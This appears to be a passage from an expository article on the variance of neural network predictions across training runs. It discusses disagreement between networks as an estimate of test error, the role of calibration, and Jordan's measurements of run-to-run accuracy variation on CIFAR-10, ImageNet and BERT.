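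Using hard votes also affects the result, because with probabilities, calibration adds $U$ to average squared bias. This may partly explain why Yang and colleagues, who compared raw network outputs with the labels, found that squared bias was clearly larger in similar networks.

The CIFAR-10 results also give a rough split of the variance by source. When only the training set changed, disagreement was 0.354. Combining this with the two CIFAR-10 rows above gives about 0.04 for the training set alone, about zero for the starting weights alone, and 0.31 for their interaction. A particular set of starting weights therefore has almost no consistent effect across training sets. In the lazy networks of Atanasov and colleagues, by contrast, most of the variance came from the starting weights alone.

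Much of this interaction may be a general sensitivity to small changes, since changing only the order of the training examples still gave a disagreement rate of 0.302.

### Calibration and disagreement

Jiang and colleagues' proof relies on calibration. Suppose a fraction $r$ of the networks vote for the first of two possible classes on each image in a group. Two networks disagree with probability $2r(1-r)$. If the ensemble is calibrated, a fraction $r$ of these images belong to the first class, so the average error rate is $r(1-r)+(1-r)r$, which equals the probability of disagreement.

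This argument does not require disagreement to equal error on each image. Images where disagreement exceeds error must offset those where error exceeds disagreement. The two would be equal on each image if every image were either so easy that all networks got it right or so hard that they all guessed at random. However, when Jiang and colleagues plotted the share of networks that misclassified each image, the images did not fall into those two groups.

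The calibration bound from Jiang and colleagues is loose in practice. For CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their weights, the gap between disagreement and test error was 0.030, compared with a bound of 0.098. An ensemble of two networks was badly calibrated, with a calibration error above 0.4, yet the disagreement between two networks was still a good estimate of test error. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know when calibration should hold.

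Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. It is meant to estimate test error without labels, but checking calibration on new data requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. They also give a shorter proof. The expected disagreement is $1-\sum_k m_k^2$, averaged over inputs, which would be the ensemble's expected error if its probabilities were correct. This quantity can be calculated for any classifier that outputs probabilities, so the result is not specific to neural networks or ensembles.

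Kirsch and Gal trained 25 wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 to test whether calibration can be assumed. They evaluated the networks on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. On both test sets, calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the empirical relationship was more reliable than the calibration bound meant to explain it.

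The objection can matter when the test data differ from the training data. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ResNets on images in one style and tested them on another. Networks trained on cartoons and tested on paintings had an error rate of 0.256 and a disagreement rate of 0.253. But networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons had an error rate of 0.672 and a disagreement rate of only 0.210. By the formula above, squared bias in the second case was 1.13 and variance was 0.21. The networks mostly made the same mistakes, which can't be detected from their disagreement rate.

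### Why accuracy can stay steady when predictions vary

Networks can vary a lot in their predictions on single images without some being much better than others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 4, 16 or 64 passes through the data. He ran each version 60,000 times and also recorded the predictions of 60,000 untrained networks.

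After 64 passes, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points, but the differences between runs were mostly luck. When Jordan divided the test images into two halves, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. He estimated that accuracy over all possible images from the same source had a standard deviation of just 0.033 points across runs.

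Errors on different images were almost independent across runs. For instance, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these events were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the observed figure was 21.83%. A run that misclassifies one image is therefore about as likely as any other run to misclassify another, so these random differences average out over a large test set.

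This gives a direct link between variance at single images and variation in test accuracy. If $e_i$ is the share of runs that misclassify image $i$, independence implies that the error rate on $n$ test images has variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n e_i(1-e_i).$$

With two classes and hard votes, $e_i(1-e_i)$ is half the prediction variance at image $i$, so the sum equals the average prediction variance divided by $2n$. Calibration makes that average equal to the error rate, so the variance of test accuracy is approximately the error rate divided by $2n$.

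For example, with an error rate of 4% and 10,000 test images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula on all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it predicted the variation between runs with an $R^2$ of 0.996. This is strong evidence that calibration holds well enough on average for ordinary test images, but it doesn't test whether the equality holds for individual images.

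Independence holds only after enough training. After four passes through the training data, assuming independence gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the measured value was 0.56, so some of these runs really were better than others. The same was true of BERT-Large, a language model that is unstable when fine-tuned on small datasets. Over 1,000 runs, its accuracy on all possible examples had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base.

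Networks with the same average accuracy can also have very different amounts of variance. Jordan found that accuracy fell to about 87.5% either when he removed 80% of the training data or when he stopped using randomly altered copies of the images. A large ensemble raised accuracy to 89.8% in the first case and 91.2% in the second. Differences between runs therefore caused more of the errors in the networks trained without altered copies.

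Shifted test data are another exception. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and estimated a standard deviation in accuracy between runs of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test images, but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. For unknown reasons, some runs are consistently better than others on sketches even though they are almost equally accurate on photographs.
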